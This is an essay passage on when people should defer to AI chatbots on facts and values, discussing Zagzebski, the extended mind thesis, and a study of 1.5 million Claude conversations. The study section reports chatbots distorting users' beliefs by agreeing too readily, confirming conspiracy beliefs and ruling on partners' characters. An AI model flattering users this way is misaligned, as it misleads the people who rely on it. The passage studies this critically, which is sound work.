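
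### Deferring to others about values

The tests measured how well the system predicts falls, not whether a 40% risk is bad enough to move a man out of a home he loves. If the daughter asks a chatbot that second question too, she is deferring to it on a value judgment.

Zagzebski thinks moral deference can be justified in the same way as any other deference. I am more likely to have true moral beliefs if I follow someone who is wiser than I am about right and wrong. She thinks it is incoherent to trust my own moral sense and give no weight to anyone else's. Most people ask a sensible friend what to do, and they would be foolish to ignore all advice until they had worked out ethics for themselves.

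Yet moral beliefs that rest only on someone's word seem odd. A man who avoids a mushroom because an expert told him it was poisonous seems sensible. If he gives up meat because a friend told him that eating it is wrong, but has no idea why it might be, he seems to be missing something, even if the friend is right. Philosophers call this the puzzle of moral deference, and Matheson cites a 2009 discussion of it by McGrath. Zagzebski could reply that the man's belief is justified even though he lacks moral understanding. This reply explains part of the oddity, and it leaves him with a reason to keep thinking after he has accepted the answer.

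It is also hard to know whom to defer to. John Cottingham objects that moral systems developed through historical accidents, which should make us doubt our ability to recognise a moral authority. The authorities may be products of the same accidents. Zagzebski agrees that the danger is serious, but replies that we can still identify some of the wisest people who ever lived, such as Socrates and the Buddha, and that we have no better alternative than to trust them and our ability to recognise them.

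Her reply is weaker when applied to a chatbot, which has no long tradition of people who have tried to live by its advice. Testers can't easily make up for this, because after a year they can count how many patients fell but not how many were right to move. They could compare the chatbot's advice with the views of a panel, but that would measure agreement, and the panel might be wrong.

Testers could instead ask families a year later whether they would make the same choice again. This is close to Zagzebski's second test for authority, which is whether a belief would survive the person's later reflection. But people get used to what they have chosen. And if the chatbot persuaded the daughter to care more about safety than she used to, she may approve of the move because her values changed.

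Some questions of value also concern what matters to one person, such as whether the daughter would rather keep her job or live near her father. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) takes the view that people must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them even if it means well. This seems most convincing for personal priorities. It is less convincing for a question such as whether cruelty is wrong, because someone who accepted the right answer on authority would at least treat people better.

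### Distortion in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues also tried to measure how often AI distorts users' beliefs, values or actions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another gave each remaining conversation separate ratings, from "none" to "severe", for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values and actions. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from automated summaries instead of reading the conversations.

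The researchers measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next. They also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. The table combines figures from their paper with those in Anthropic's summary of it.

| What the AI could distort | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
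|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirming that the user is the target of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | Ruling on whether the user's partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | Writing messages that the user sends to a partner unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

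The figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The study probably undercounts actual distortion, because users who regret a message may never come back to say so. It also covers only Claude, and two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, though the company had little to gain from results like these.

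In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. People who choose to rate a conversation may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Even so, a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that she was right to defer.

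It would also be hard to show that the AI was usually right in these conversations. The beliefs at risk were most often about what someone else was thinking, and the chatbot most often distorted them by agreeing with the user too readily. If the daughter asks whether her brother is selfish for refusing to help pay for the home, the chatbot has heard only her side and can't know what he would have said, however good its judgement is.

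Many of the users did check, asking the AI questions such as "am I wrong?" In some of the worst conversations, they asked repeatedly and took each confirmation as further proof. But they were seeking reassurance from the same AI that had misled them. The daughter would learn more by phoning her brother than by asking the AI again.

Sharma and colleagues say deference becomes disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. On their account, accepting an accurate estimate of her father's risk doesn't disempower the daughter.

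### The case for accepting answers automatically

Thinking critically takes time. According to an argument from the philosophy of mind, constant scrutiny might also prevent a tool from becoming part of a person's own thinking.

Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that minds can extend beyond the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, but choosing the button and turning the shape on the screen takes only about 300. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should call it thinking when it happens outside.

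Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with the example of two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. They think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

A notebook has to meet certain conditions to count as part of someone's memory. According to a passage from the paper, quoted in the blog post *Reclaim your extended mind*, Otto regularly consults his notebook, can easily get at its contents and automatically endorses what he finds there. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. If he checked every address against a map, the notebook would be more like a reference book than a memory.

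The blog's author thinks AI agents fit these conditions almost perfectly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) disagrees, because people should not automatically endorse what language models tell them. It concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders" for tools that extend a person's abilities without requiring automatic endorsement. Unlike a notebook, such a tool can adapt to its user, so someone could use it to manipulate her.

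Even if the daughter could make the AI part of her mind, it isn't obvious why she should want to. She would gain speed and free up attention, and she can weigh those benefits when deciding whether a check is worth the time and effort. Many philosophers also reject the idea of an extended mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that this dispute may not matter much. On its view, if people reason with a system's support, anyone who disrupts that support should have a good justification, whether or not the system is literally part of the users' minds. That seems a fair objection to constantly forcing users to pause, though preventing serious errors could be justification enough.

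The last of Otto's conditions also makes the argument less opposed to critical thinking than it looks. Otto trusts his notebook automatically because he accepted each entry when he wrote it down. The daughter hasn't yet accepted a chatbot's new answer in this way, but she could consider it carefully, save it in her notes, and rely on the notes without question from then on. Even Inga would presumably start to doubt her memory if she reached 53rd Street and found a car park.

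Clark himself now asks for something similar. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports that in a 2025 discussion of generative AI, he accepted that AI systems can in principle become parts of an extended mind, but called for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical practices that keep outside aids from degrading a person's own thinking. People need to choose carefully which mental work they hand to AI. Otto, for example, should be careful about what he writes in his notebook and who else can edit it, though he doesn't need to check it every time he opens it.

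### Which uses each reason covers

Autonomy applies to every use of AI, but it requires little thought, perhaps a few seconds a year for a spellchecker. The daughter needs some reason to think the system is better than she is at this kind of question, and she should be willing to reconsider if that changes.

Understanding matters more in some roles than others. A medical student needs to understand almost everything she looks up about medicine, and her teacher has to be able to explain it. A woman whose father has had falls needs to understand them well enough to help prevent more, but she can follow the same AI's advice about her boiler without understanding it. If she has to explain a decision to someone it affects, she needs to have thought through the reasons herself, even in a field where she will never be an expert.

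The reasons for caution about moral deference depend on the subject, and they can apply to requests that look routine. Asking the chatbot to translate the daughter's letter to her brother may raise no question of value, but asking it to make the letter firmer probably does. In the same conversation, she can ask about her father's risk of falling and about whether he should move, and she will get equally fluent answers to both. She has to notice for herself that the tests covered only the question about falling.
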